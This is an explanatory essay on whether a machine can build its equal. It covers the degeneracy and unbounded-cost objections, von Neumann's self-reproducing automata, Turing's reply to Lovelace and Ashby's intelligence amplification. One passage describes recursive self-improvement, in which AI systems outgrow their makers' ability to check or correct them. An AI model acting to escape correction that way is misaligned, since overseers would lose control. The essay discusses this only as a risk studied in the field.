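# Can a machine build something as complex as itself? The degeneracy claim, the unbounded-cost argument and recursive self-improvement

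## The two claims and the meanings of "complex"

A self-replicating machine builds a working copy of itself from materials it finds around it. A self-improving machine makes itself more capable or builds a more capable version of itself. Living cells copy themselves, and since the late 1940s mathematicians and engineers have studied how an artificial machine could do so. Self-improvement has been a topic in artificial intelligence (AI) for about as long. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, an early landmark of the field, listed it among the topics to study, as Hall (2007) recounts in *Self-improving AI*. Both kinds of machine have faced two objections of principle.

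One claim, the degeneracy claim, is that whatever a machine builds must be less complex than the machine. A team that studied self-replicating systems for NASA in 1980 listed it among the objections people commonly raise, and called it the "necessary degeneracy" of machine construction in *Theoretical Background*, a chapter of their study. Their example is that an automated assembly line can make an automobile, but no number of automobiles will ever make an assembly line. The team did not accept the claim, and found no "insoluble paradoxes" in the idea of a self-replicating machine.

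The example is true but proves little about machines in general. A car can't build a factory because it has no arms, no store of parts and no instructions for building anything. The degeneracy claim is about what must be true of every possible machine.

The other objection, the unbounded-cost argument, is that the energy or effort a machine needs to build something grows without limit as the product's complexity approaches the machine's own. On this view, a machine can build something nearly as complex as itself, but not equally complex. The software tester James Bach, in *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It* (2007), made a prediction of this kind about AI.

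A machine that built its equal with finite resources would refute both objections. Whether any machine has done so depends on what "built" and "equal" mean, and much of the disagreement comes from people using these words differently.

### An old intuition

Both objections resemble the idea that nothing can come out of a process that did not go into it. René Descartes gave this idea a classic form in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), where he took it as obvious that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself. In his examples, only something that contains everything found in a stone, either as it stands or in some "higher form", can produce the stone, and only something of at least the same order of perfection as heat can make a cold object hot.

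Descartes used the principle in a proof of God's existence. When the Dutch theologian Caterus questioned him about it, he gave the example of someone who has in mind the design of a very intricate machine. In *Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies*, he allowed that this person might have seen such a machine, known a great deal of mechanics, or had a mind subtle enough to invent it unaided. He held that in every case the cause already contained all the intricacy found in the idea.

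Descartes's principle is weaker than the degeneracy claim. He wrote "at least as much", so a machine could build its equal but nothing greater. He also ranked "reality" by kind of thing rather than number of parts, placing substances above their qualities and an infinite substance above any finite one.

Descartes's critics objected in the Second Objections that flies and plants come from sun, rain and earth, which have no life. Descartes replied that animals have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, or that if they do, it came from some further cause, so sun, rain and earth were not the whole cause. This reply makes his principle very hard to test, because whenever a product exceeds its builder, a defender can count something else as part of the cause. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, mocks a similar move by pointing out that if a builder is by definition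 as clever as whatever it builds, Einstein's mother must have been a very good physicist.

The other early case is a joke attributed to Queen Christina of Sweden. When Descartes told her that animals are a kind of machine, she is said to have pointed to a clock and told him to see that it produced offspring. Sipper and Reggia (2001) give this version in an article on self-replication, while other writers have a watch and baby watches. The story is probably invented. For *Animals and Machines*, Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin searched the literature and wrote to historians who specialise in Descartes and in the queen. They found no version older than a 1924 text by the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset.

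The objection is older than that. Taylor and Dorin quote the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle, who wrote in 1683 that a male and a female "dog-machine" left side by side will eventually produce a third little machine, while two watches never will. He was right about watches, but no watchmaker had tried to make one that reproduced, so watches were no better evidence than the cars.

### What "produce" can mean

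In 1802 the English clergyman William Paley imagined a watch containing moulds, files and other tools that made further watches as it ran. The watch made these others but did not design them. Paley, whom Taylor and Dorin also discuss, took the idea seriously but thought a designer was still needed, because someone had to work out the first watch.

"Produce" covers at least four activities:

- **Assembling from instructions** is joining parts in the way a plan lays down.
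- **Copying** is reproducing a pattern without interpreting it, as a photocopier does.
- **Designing** is arriving at a plan that nobody had before.
- **Understanding** is knowing why the product works, well enough to explain it or to predict what it will do.

Assembling and copying can look alike from outside. Sipper and Reggia distinguish them with the example of an architect who wants to reproduce a studio. The construction crew reads the blueprint and builds what it describes, including a photocopier. The crew then photocopies the same blueprint, which does not require being able to read it, and leaves the copy in the new studio.

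How much a copy proves depends on what the builder started with. The NASA team considered a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. The first robot produces a duplicate of itself but achieves almost nothing, because whoever supplied the second robot did almost all the work. A fair test of the degeneracy claim therefore has to specify which parts the builder receives and how complicated they are.

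A machine can build a copy of itself whether or not it can understand itself. It can follow a tape of instructions and finish the duplicate, in the NASA team's words, "without really understanding what it is doing". A bacterium also divides without understanding how. The list of objections in the team's chapter suggests that some people had told the team that a machine would have to "comprehend" itself before it could reproduce, and that a part cannot comprehend the whole.

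Hall uses living cells as an existence proof that a physical system can build its equal, and a bacterium does show this. But it is weak evidence that an AI can devise a better AI, because a bacterium works from a plan it inherited. A self-replicating factory could work by assembly and copying alone. Self-improvement in any strong sense also needs design, and a machine that copies itself perfectly may be unable to design.

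### What "complex" can mean

The NASA chapter gives two versions of the degeneracy claim, one sentence apart. In one, machines can only produce machines "less complex than themselves". In the other, a machine can never make a machine "as good as itself". Complexity and goodness are different, and people in this debate may use "complex" to mean any of four measures.

The simplest meaning of complexity is the number of parts a thing has. A second is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the thing. A third is capability, which is what the thing can do. The last is the work needed to make it, measured in energy, time or labour.

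Something can easily have many parts and a short description. Yudkowsky's example is the Mandelbrot set, a figure that looks immensely complicated, with endless swirls at every magnification, yet a very short equation generates all of it.

A chess program illustrates all four measures. One reader commented under Bach's essay that the KIM-1, a small computer the reader had owned in about 1975, played chess with one kilobyte (8,192 bits) of memory. The programmer of such a program has tens of billions of nerve cells, would take vastly more than 8,192 bits to describe, and needed some twenty years of upbringing and schooling, while the program needed perhaps a few months of work. The programmer is therefore far more complex on those three measures. On the fourth, capability, the comparison depends on the task. Stronger chess programs, though still tiny compared with a human being, beat the people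 who wrote them, but they can't do anything else. Bach makes the fair point that losing to a computer at chess is no evidence that it can help with your taxes.

A chess program can also be a builder. Programmers have long been able to write a short program that works backwards from every possible checkmate and lists the correct result for each position with only a few pieces left. The list, called an endgame table, takes up gigabytes. The table has far more parts than the program, but its description length can exceed the program's by no more than a small constant, because anyone who has the program can run it and get the table back. The table is also more capable than an ordinary chess program in the endings it covers, since it gives perfect play at once, while an ordinary program searching under a time limit can make mistakes.

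| Measure | A programmer writes a chess program | A program computes an endgame table |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | Builder far ahead | Product far ahead |
| Description length | Builder far ahead | Product ahead by a small constant at most |
| Capability | Product can be ahead at chess, builder at nearly everything else | Product ahead in the endings it covers |
| Work needed to make it | Builder far ahead | Depends on how one weighs human labour against computing time |

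So the degeneracy claim is plainly false of the table if complexity means the number of parts, but something close to it is true if complexity means description length. A proof that uses one meaning doesn't settle the question for the other. Capability is the measure that matters to anyone who wants to know what a machine might do in the world, but it is also the hardest to put on a single scale.

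The work measure makes part of the unbounded-cost argument's conclusion true by definition. If "more complex" just means "takes more work to make", then the work must rise with complexity. The argument still needs a reason why the work should become infinite, and why this should happen at the builder's own level of complexity rather than far above it.

The work required also depends on the method. The roboticist Alan Winfield asked how much energy it would take to produce an AI equal to a human by artificial evolution, which means breeding and selecting programs over many generations. He suspected the amount would be "colossal", perhaps enough to rule the method out in practice. But it would still be finite, and his guess doesn't apply to other methods.

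### Three shapes of limit

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that progress gets harder. They disagree, often without noticing, about the shape of the curve.

Suppose the builder's own capability is 100 on some scale, and reaching level x costs a total of 100/(100 − x) units. Level 90 then costs 10 units, level 99 costs 100, and level 99.9 costs 1,000. No finite budget is enough to reach level 100. Level 100 is therefore a cost asymptote, a finite level at which the cost becomes infinite. The unbounded-cost argument requires a cost asymptote exactly at the builder's level.

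Suppose instead that the first ten points take one unit of resources and each further ten take twice as much as the ten before. Reaching level 90 then takes 511 units, level 100 takes 1,023 and level 110 takes 2,047. Returns diminish because each ten-point gain takes more resources than the last, but this doesn't imply a ceiling.

At level 90, the doubling rule costs about fifty times as much as the rule with the asymptote, but only the doubling rule lets the builder pass 100. Steeply rising costs are therefore weak evidence for an asymptote. An observer would need to know how the curve continues, or have a theoretical reason why it must rise without bound at a particular point.

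A plateau is a level of capability that further spending approaches but never passes. Every cost asymptote produces a plateau when capability is plotted against spending, but a plateau can also arrive at a modest cost. The endgame table reaches perfect play in its positions after a finite computation, and more computing adds nothing. Other plateaus are limits of a particular method. Hall describes early learning programs that seemed to work well and then "ran out of steam", and a better method might keep improving past that point. A plateau can also lie above the builder's level. The endgame table plays its positions better than the program that computed it, at least when that program has to move against the clock.

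The "singularity" of popular writing about AI is different from all of these. In its mathematical form, capability goes to infinity by some finite date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives one condition for this, which is that the time each round of improvement takes must shrink rapidly towards zero. Machines could still far surpass their builders if growth didn't meet that condition.

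### What depends on the answer

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2015). He reasoned that such a machine could design a better one. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to make a more capable successor, which then does the same. Much of the worry about AI risk is that this process could happen so fast that systems outgrow their makers' ability to check or correct them before anyone has made sure they are safe.

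If either objection held for capability, and for design as well as copying, runaway self-improvement could not begin. Under the degeneracy claim, each AI could build only a weaker one. Under the unbounded-cost argument, an AI's successors could come close to its capability but never match it. The degeneracy claim would also mean that people, if they count as machines, could not build an AI as capable as themselves. If people don't count as machines, a defender of the claim has to explain why they are exempt.

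An objection that held only for description length would not give that assurance, as the endgame table shows. Some dangers would remain even if the full version held, because a system weaker than its makers overall can still outperform them at one thing that matters.

But the failure of both objections does not prove that a runaway is coming. Hall points out that an AI able to build its equal might still be unable to improve without limit. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving systems will quickly become far more intelligent than people because, he argues, the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not supported. His argument does not depend on any law against machines building their equals. The mathematician John von Neumann, in a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *singularity part 5*, expected complexity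 to decline on one side of a critical size and grow on the other.

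## 1948 to 1953: von Neumann's threshold between decline and growth

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) described two lines of thought about machines that build machines. Each seems obvious on its own, but they contradict each other. The book, published nine years after his death, contains five lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949, and the contradiction comes from the last.

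One argument for the degeneracy claim starts from machine tools, whereas the example of the car and the assembly line gave no argument for it. A lathe is more complicated than the parts people make on it, and the same seems to hold generally. For an automaton (a machine that runs by itself according to fixed rules) to build another, it must contain a complete description of the other and rules for carrying out the work. So it seems to contain everything the product contains and something more.

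The other line of argument starts from the fact that organisms produce organisms like themselves and, over the course of evolution, more complex ones. Today's organisms descend from far simpler ones, and von Neumann thought it inconceivable that those early organisms could have contained any kind of description of the later ones.

Von Neumann had presented the same conflict in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* at the Hixon Symposium, a September 1948 meeting in Pasadena about the brain and behaviour. He granted that "a certain degenerating tendency" sounds plausible, but thought it clearly contradicted what happens in nature.

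Anyone who counts living cells as machines could stop there. Von Neumann went on because nobody understood organisms well enough, so a defender of the degeneracy claim could suppose that they have some ingredient machines lack. He wanted an example among artificial machines, which people understand completely because they specified them. The machine could exist only on paper, as long as a finite set of rules covered everything it did.

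### Complication and the critical size

Von Neumann used "complication" to mean "the potentiality to do things". He cared about how involved a machine's purposeful operations are, not how involved the machine itself is. Of the four measures of complexity in the previous section, capability is the closest to what he meant.

He concluded that each line of thought is right on one side of a critical size. A machine below that size builds machines simpler than itself, but above it the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine building others that are more complex and more capable than itself. He said he had no good estimate of the critical size, but guessed that it was in the millions of parts for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

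In that guess, von Neumann measured complication by the number of parts, although he had just defined it as capability. He knew this was a stopgap and called it the crudest possible standard. He said nobody yet knew what complication was or how to measure it, and he hoped that a few well-understood examples would lead to a definition. Physicists had likewise worked through simple mechanical and thermal systems for a long time before arriving at the right concepts of energy and entropy.

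The idea of a threshold owed a lot to Alan Turing's work on computation in the 1930s. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite number of internal states that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Turing showed that some of these machines are universal, meaning they can do whatever any other Turing machine does, even a much more complicated one, if given a description of it on the tape. Von Neumann stressed that this works only above a definite minimum of complexity. Once a machine is above that minimum, it needs only more elaborate instructions to do more complicated things, but below it some tasks are impossible whatever the instructions. He expected a similar minimum to exist for machines that build other machines.

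Von Neumann's claim about growth has better support than his claim about decline. One working design is enough to show that complexity can hold steady or grow, and he had the outline of one. To show that every machine below the critical size builds only simpler machines, he would have needed a definition of complexity and a proof that covered all small machines, and he had neither. The words "if properly arranged" matter because size alone isn't enough above the threshold. An airliner, for example, has millions of parts but doesn't build other machines.

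The published wording of the lectures may not be exactly von Neumann's. The tape recording came out badly and no longer exists, and von Neumann never corrected the typescript. His editor, the philosopher and computer scientist Arthur Burks, reconstructed much of it using two sets of notes taken by listeners. But the conclusion does not depend on Burks's editing, because von Neumann also wrote in the Hixon paper of a minimum level below which complication is degenerative and above which it can sustain itself or even increase.

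### A builder, a copier and a tape

Von Neumann chose starting parts at the level of switches, girders and muscles. Parts as elaborate as whole organisms would already have the abilities he needed to explain, while starting from single atoms would have left him stuck on problems of chemistry before he reached any question about organisation. He admitted that only common sense could justify the choice.

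In three talks to friends in June 1948, von Neumann described eight kinds of parts. Four handle signals: one passes on a signal from any of its inputs, one needs two signals at once, one passes on a signal unless a second signal blocks it, and one produces signals. The others are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that shrinks to zero length when it receives a signal, an organ that welds parts together, and an organ that cuts them apart. The machine floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of these parts. When one drifts against it, the machine tests the part to identify it, for instance by checking whether it carries a signal, which would distinguish a signal organ from a girder.

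The machine's tape is also made of girders, joined in a chain. A girder sticking out at a joint stands for 1, and a bare joint stands for 0. Any description of a machine can take this form, because any notation can be turned into ones and zeros. Von Neumann preferred to describe a machine by listing the steps for building it rather than its parts and connections.

Write *d(m)* for the tape that describes a machine *m*. The design has three components. The constructor, A, reads *d(m)* and builds *m* from the floating parts. The copier, B, takes in any tape and puts out two copies of it, without interpreting what is on it. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off. In the version from the Illinois lectures, they work as follows:

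1. C starts B, which turns the tape *d(m)* into two identical tapes.
2. C starts A, which builds *m* from one of the tapes and uses that tape up as it goes.
3. C ties the remaining tape to *m* and cuts the two loose.

The artificial-life researcher Barry McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000), writes this compactly by treating A, B and C together as one machine, *u₀*:

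*u₀* + *d(m)* → *m* + *d(m)*

Von Neumann pointed out that this doesn't yet break the degeneracy claim. The process needed both *u₀* and a description of *m*. The description alone is, on any reasonable view, as complex as *m*, so the inputs together were more complex than the machine they produced.

But *m* can be any machine that A is able to build, and *u₀* is one of them. Putting *u₀* in the place of *m* gives

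*u₀* + *d(u₀)* → *u₀* + *d(u₀)*

Now the product is the same as the builder, tape included. The reasoning is not circular, because von Neumann defined A and B before he mentioned any particular *m* and defined C to work for every *m*, so he was free to choose an *m* that contains all three. None of the three can reproduce on its own. C can only start and stop the others, and join and separate things.

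In this version the parent uses up its own tape, so it can't reproduce again. Burks pointed out in an editorial note that it could if B made three copies instead of two. In the Hixon paper von Neumann put the building before the copying, but the result is the same.

### Why the description does not have to contain itself

In 1952 von Neumann began a manuscript that moved his scheme from floating parts to a grid of square cells, as the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had suggested. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, explains that at each time step every cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. One state is blank. Twenty belong to the working elements, which carry, combine and delay signals. The other eight are temporary states that a blank cell goes through while incoming signals turn it into one of those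 elements.

A machine on the grid is a pattern of cells, and it builds by sending signals along an arm, which is also a path of cells. The arm reaches to the far corner of an empty rectangle. It then sweeps back and forth, and on each return it sets the cells of two rows to the states listed on the tape. When the arm has finished the rectangle, it sends in a starting signal and withdraws. The new machine has to stay inactive until then because it could interfere with its own construction if it started running half-built.

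The grid allows an exact version of the objection that a machine cannot contain its own plan. A description in von Neumann's code has six numbers for the position and size of the rectangle, then one number for the state of each cell, with commas between the numbers and a full stop at the end. A machine in a 10-by-10 rectangle has 100 cells. Its description has 106 numbers, 105 commas and the full stop, so it takes up at least 212 cells and can't fit inside the machine. A larger machine has the same problem because its description is longer too. If the machine includes the 212-cell tape, for example, it has 312 cells, and its description needs at least 636.

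The solution is for the tape to describe only *u₀*, not itself. A builds a new *u₀* without a tape, and B then gives it a copy of the old tape. The machine therefore uses the same tape twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a pattern to copy. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, identifies this double use as the fundamental feature of the design. The builders in Sipper and Reggia's example do the same when they follow a blueprint and then photocopy it.

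Von Neumann traced the error in the degeneracy argument to the copying step. B has a fixed size, but it can copy a tape of any length. So a machine that can copy plans need not be larger or better organised than what it builds, though that requirement seems right for a machine working from a built-in plan.

Von Neumann also considered a machine with no tape, which would examine itself and build what it found. He worried that the signals needed to examine an active machine could set it off and change it before the examination was over. A tape is passive, so it avoids this problem. He also suspected that direct copying would run into logical contradictions like those that arise when a definition refers to a list containing that same definition. If he meant that no machine could reproduce this way, his suspicion was too strong. Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* cites designs by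 Richard Laing and by Ibáñez and colleagues for systems that reproduce by inspecting themselves.

The grid also bears on the unbounded-cost argument. Each extra pair of rows requires another sweep of the arm and a longer stretch of tape, so the number of steps rises with the size of the product. It doesn't jump when the product reaches the builder's own size, and it stays finite at that size and beyond. The model leaves out energy, so this result applies only to the number of steps.

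### Offspring with more machinery than the parent

So far the builder has only matched itself. To get growth, von Neumann added a further machine, D, to the description. D can be anything A is able to build. With *u₀* + D in the place of *m*, the formula becomes

*u₀* + *d(u₀* + D*)* → *u₀* + D + *d(u₀* + D*)*

The parent consists of A, B, C and a tape, and the offspring has all of these plus D. The offspring therefore has more parts than its parent, and if D is a calculating machine, it can do sums that its parent couldn't. So the degeneracy claim is false whether complexity is measured by number of parts or by capability, at least where suitable parts are within reach and the right tape already exists.

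The growth lasts only one generation, because the offspring carries a description of *u₀* + D and so produces exact copies of itself. The parent's tape already contained the description of D, so the offspring has gained almost nothing in description length.

For complexity to keep rising, the tape has to change. Von Neumann considered what happens when one element changes at random. A change in the parent's own A, B or C usually stops it from reproducing properly. A change in the tape's description of A, B or C produces an altered offspring that is probably sterile. But a change in the description of D produces an offspring that has a different machine, D′, in place of D and can pass D′ on. He compared this with heritable mutation in living things, where most random changes are also harmful.

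McMullin concludes from this that for every D there is a self-reproducing machine made of *u₀*, D and a tape that describes both. There are infinitely many of these machines, with no upper limit on their complexity, and changes to the tape lead from one to another. The logic of construction therefore doesn't prevent a line of machines from starting simple and becoming arbitrarily complex. McMullin's argument shows that such paths exist, but the construction gives no probability that random changes will follow one.

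Taylor adds that a tape suits this purpose better than self-inspection because the tape stores the instructions for reproducing separately from the description of D. Changes to the description of D therefore cannot damage the ability to reproduce. A machine that copies itself by inspection may have no part that can be changed this safely.

### What counts as building an equal

Nobody thinks the spread of fire or the growth of crystals refutes the degeneracy claim. Burks gives the example of a grid of on/off cells in which a cell turns on whenever one of its neighbours is on, so a single "on" cell soon surrounds itself with copies. By a loose definition, that cell is a machine that makes its equal, and the critical size would be one cell.

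To exclude such cases, Burks wanted to require some minimum complexity, and he proposed that a self-reproducing machine must also be able to do any computation that a Turing machine can do. Von Neumann's design meets this requirement, because the grid can hold a universal computer joined to the constructor. But in 1973 Gabor Herman showed that the requirement isn't enough to exclude trivial cases, by describing a system in which a machine meets it and still reproduces trivially.

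Burks had seen that a designer could cheat by putting a whole general-purpose computer in every cell of the grid, which makes a universal computer easy to build and a self-reproducing one not much harder. He therefore also required each cell to have relatively few states. Von Neumann had used 29, and Edgar Codd later managed with eight. Codd used a computer to trace what each trial set of rules would do. During a run meant for something else, he came across one of his main techniques, a signal that bounces back from a cell and reveals its state.

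In 1984 Christopher Langton dropped the requirement of universality. Langton argued that it was stronger than necessary, because living things reproduce without being able to build every possible machine. Langton required only that the machine direct its own copying, using stored information both as instructions and as a pattern to copy. Langton designed a loop of about 150 cells that does this. Signals travel round the loop and make it grow an arm, which turns three corners and closes into a second loop. *From Idea to Reality* puts the size of von Neumann's machine and its tape at about 200,000 cells. That was far too many for the computers of the time, and the first working version, with some simplifications, did not appear until 1995.

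These figures show that the guess of "millions of parts" means little by itself, because the critical size for reproduction depends on how much each part can do. Von Neumann had noticed in 1948 that a designer could shorten the list of parts to a single kind by giving that part many functions. Each cell on his grid is itself a small machine, so 200,000 cells may amount to about as much machinery as millions of simpler parts. Langton's loop, by contrast, is small because it can do far less than von Neumann's machine.

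The loop can make only more loops. It has no place for a description of D, so it can't produce more capable offspring. McMullin thinks this is why the long argument about trivial reproduction missed the point. In his reading, von Neumann's problem was how machines could produce more complicated machines, and exact reproduction was just the borderline case between decline and growth. Taylor agrees, and suggests judging a self-reproducing system by its heredity. A crystal has few or no variants that would reproduce in their changed form, while von Neumann's machine has an unlimited number.

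The texts mostly support McMullin. In the Illinois lectures the dilemma about complexity comes first, and self-reproduction enters later, when *u₀* replaces *m*. Von Neumann also mentioned crystals there, and suggested that true self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on mutations. The 1952 manuscript supports McMullin somewhat less clearly. It opens with five questions. The fourth is whether a machine can build its exact equal, and the fifth is whether machines building machines can progress from simple types to more complicated ones. Von Neumann promised positive answers on building and self-reproduction, but said that a similar answer to the fifth question would have limited value until someone had stated the question more precisely. So growth may well have been his aim, but reproduction is what he worked out in detail.

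"Universal" also has a limited meaning here. Burks describes the grid constructor as able to build any machine that is inactive when it is new. Other patterns can exist only as starting states, because no earlier arrangement of the grid leads to them, so no builder can make them, however complex it is.

### Building a machine and knowing what it will do

The constructor needs a description of *m*'s mechanism, but not of its behavior. Von Neumann thought this distinction becomes important in complicated machines. It is easier to say what a simple machine does than to build it, but he suspected that the reverse is true of very complicated ones.

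He used the recognition of triangles as an example. A geometrical definition of a triangle is short, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with only the corners drawn, and triangles that are only a shaded patch. Each addition makes the definition longer, and triangles are a tiny part of what people can recognise. The shortest full account of visual likeness might be a wiring diagram of the visual part of the brain.

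Von Neumann said he was relying on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, "twisting" it a little. Burks knew of no such theorem, so he wrote to Gödel. Gödel replied that he could only guess, since he had never discussed the subject with von Neumann. He thought the most likely candidate was his result that nobody can define truth for the sentences of a language within that language. It follows that describing what a mechanism does can require more abstract concepts than describing the mechanism. But Gödel warned that this implies nothing about the number of symbols each description needs, and that the description of the behaviour might well be shorter.

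Gödel then offered a better example, the universal Turing machine. Its mechanism has a short description, but Turing had proved that no general procedure can predict what such machines will do, so a complete account of its behaviour would have to be an endless list of cases. Gödel suggested that complicated finite machines might come close to this extreme, which would fit von Neumann's conjecture.

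This claim is weaker than it sounds in the lectures. Turing's result rules out a single method that predicts what every machine will do, but it allows reliable predictions about many particular machines. Engineers know what a lathe will do, for example. The constructor can build D from a tape, but it has no way to predict what D will do or to tell whether D is worth having.

### Where a better tape comes from

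The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who had attended the Hixon Symposium, summed up the argument in 1952. He wrote that complex enough machines are free of a limitation we naturally infer from all our experience with simple ones, that a machine built by another machine needs no greater specification than its builder and will usually be simpler. A Turing machine with an assembler and a tape duplicator could gather parts, build a machine like itself, give it the program and release it.

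McCulloch then added that such a machine could learn, and so could make other machines better suited to their surroundings. That conclusion does not follow from the construction. B copies the tape without reading it as instructions, and A builds whatever the tape describes. If the tape describes a better machine, the offspring will be better, but no part of *u₀* determines what a better machine would be.

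The construction also depends on favorable surroundings. Von Neumann assumed that finished parts would always be within reach. He left fuel and energy for later, when he thought he might add a battery to the list of parts. The building site has to be free of other active machines, since a collision could cause unpredictable malfunctions. *From Idea to Reality* points out that the machine also cannot repair itself, so damage from outside could easily stop it. Von Neumann dealt with faulty components in separate work. None of this weakens the logical result, but a physical replicator would need a source of parts and power.

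Self-copying programs can rely heavily on their surroundings. Tierra is a computer system in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory. In Taylor's analysis, the operating system performs most of the functions of A and C, and the programs carry only the copier and whatever else they have acquired. The programs can evolve, but the rules that interpret their instructions can't, because no program contains a description of those rules.

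A human designer can write a better tape, but then the improvement comes from the designer. Random changes can also improve the tape, if enough offspring survive and something favours the better ones. Von Neumann thought conflicts between machines on the grid might lead to natural selection, though perhaps only under quite complicated conditions.

He also mentioned a possibility much closer to self-improvement, in which a machine contains devices that rewrite parts of its own tape in response to what has happened to it, so that its offspring inherit the results of its experience. He saw no difficulty in building such devices, but thought the idea needed "very considerable additional analyses" before it became really relevant. He meant to say more about it later in the manuscript, but stopped work in 1953 before reaching that part.

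## 1950 to 1977: whether a machine can outdo its designer

Von Neumann's constructor needs a better tape to build a better machine. If people have to write every such tape, it seems that machines can never get beyond what people know how to specify. Ada Lovelace made a similar objection in the 1840s, when she described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had no pretensions to "originate anything" and could do only what people know how to order it to perform.

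### Turing's reply to Lovelace

Turing (1950) quoted Lovelace's remark in a paper on whether machines can think. He pointed out that she had seen no evidence that the Engine could originate anything, which doesn't show that it couldn't. With enough speed and storage, the Engine could have imitated any other digital machine, so if any such machine can learn, the Engine could have learned too.

A common variant of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once, a mistake to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but someone who writes them down still does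 not know what most of those moves are, so a machine that works them out adds knowledge that the writer of the rules did not have.

Turing also compared minds to atomic piles, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, but that a few are "supercritical" and can produce a whole theory from a single idea. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

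To put Turing's comparison into numbers, suppose each idea leads to *k* further ideas on average, and each of those to *k* more. If *k* is below 1, one idea from outside produces 1/(1 − *k*) ideas in total, including itself. That makes 2 ideas when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. From *k* = 1 upwards, the expected total has no limit. The curve has the same shape as a cost asymptote, but the output becomes infinite while the cost of the first idea stays the same. Von Neumann's critical size and I. J. Good's later intelligence explosion are similar thresholds. Turing had no evidence that a machine could cross this one, and he described the comparison as a recitation "tending to produce belief".

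Turing's practical proposal was to teach machines. He thought a program that could pass for a person in conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need fifty years to write it. He thought it would be quicker to write a simple "child machine" and educate it. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to cure it.

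The teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. Lovelace's description would no longer fit, because the machine would be doing things that nobody had known how to order it to do.

Turing noted that if a teacher can communicate only by rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed their number. A child who had to discover a poem's text by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted other channels too, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders.

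Turing also recommended a random element. For example, to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, one can try 51, 52, 53 and so on, or pick numbers at random. Going in order is the better method here, because the only answer is 81, which comes up on the 31st try. But Turing worried that an orderly search might first have to get through an enormous stretch without any solutions. He thought random search was better for learning, because learning probably has a great many satisfactory solutions.

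### Ashby and the source of the added design

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave random variation a larger role. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), he argued that a machine can outplay its designer, provided the designer lets it learn from results. The machine varies its play at random and keeps the variations that win. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* contrasts this machine with one that can play no better than its programmer because the programmer specifies every good move.

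Beyond chess, Ashby challenged the assumption, used in one traditional argument for the existence of God, that nothing can show more design than its designer put into it. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a group of Ashby's papers, summarizes his argument that a machine using information from its own experience can eventually show more design than its designer gave it, because the environment has supplied the rest. On this view, the true designer is the person and the environment together.

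Ashby worked out the mechanism in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), which appears in the same group. He argued that producing answers is easy, because any random source will eventually produce all of them, and that intelligence lies in selecting among them. His example is the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 signs, about 73 binary digits can encode the equation. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code of left and right turns, spell it out more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might write it too, along with any number of false equations. As the child learns mathematics, the false ones stop appearing.

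He then took up a new form of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. Medieval engineers, he suggested, could have argued in the same way that no machine can give out more work than a person puts in. But a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running, because the coal supplies much more energy than the stoker uses to move it. Selection can likewise happen in two stages, as when a gardener chooses a sieve and the sieve separates the stones from the soil.

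In another of Ashby's examples, someone who knows two plumbers decides which one to call, a choice of one bit (a single yes-or-no decision). A secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. One bit has determined a much larger selection, but only because somebody had already compiled the directory, just as the stoker could run the factory only because the coal already held the energy. Amplification in Ashby's sense draws on information from elsewhere, as he himself accepted. His *What is an intelligent machine?* states that people and computers alike can select better than chance only as a result of information they have received and processed.

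By that rule, the added design in the chess machine comes from the results of games, which show which moves are good. The random source provides variety, but it produces bad moves as readily as good ones. Turing's limit on rewards and punishments applies here too. A win or a loss carries at most one bit, so a machine that learns only from results needs at least a thousand games to gain a thousand bits.

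Ashby had also built a working example, the homeostat, made of four connected boxes of electrical components, each with a needle. Whenever the needles were not stable at the centre, the machine changed its own settings until they were. It drew the settings from about 300,000 random combinations. Ashby had specified only the test for stability and had not worked out beforehand which combinations would pass it.

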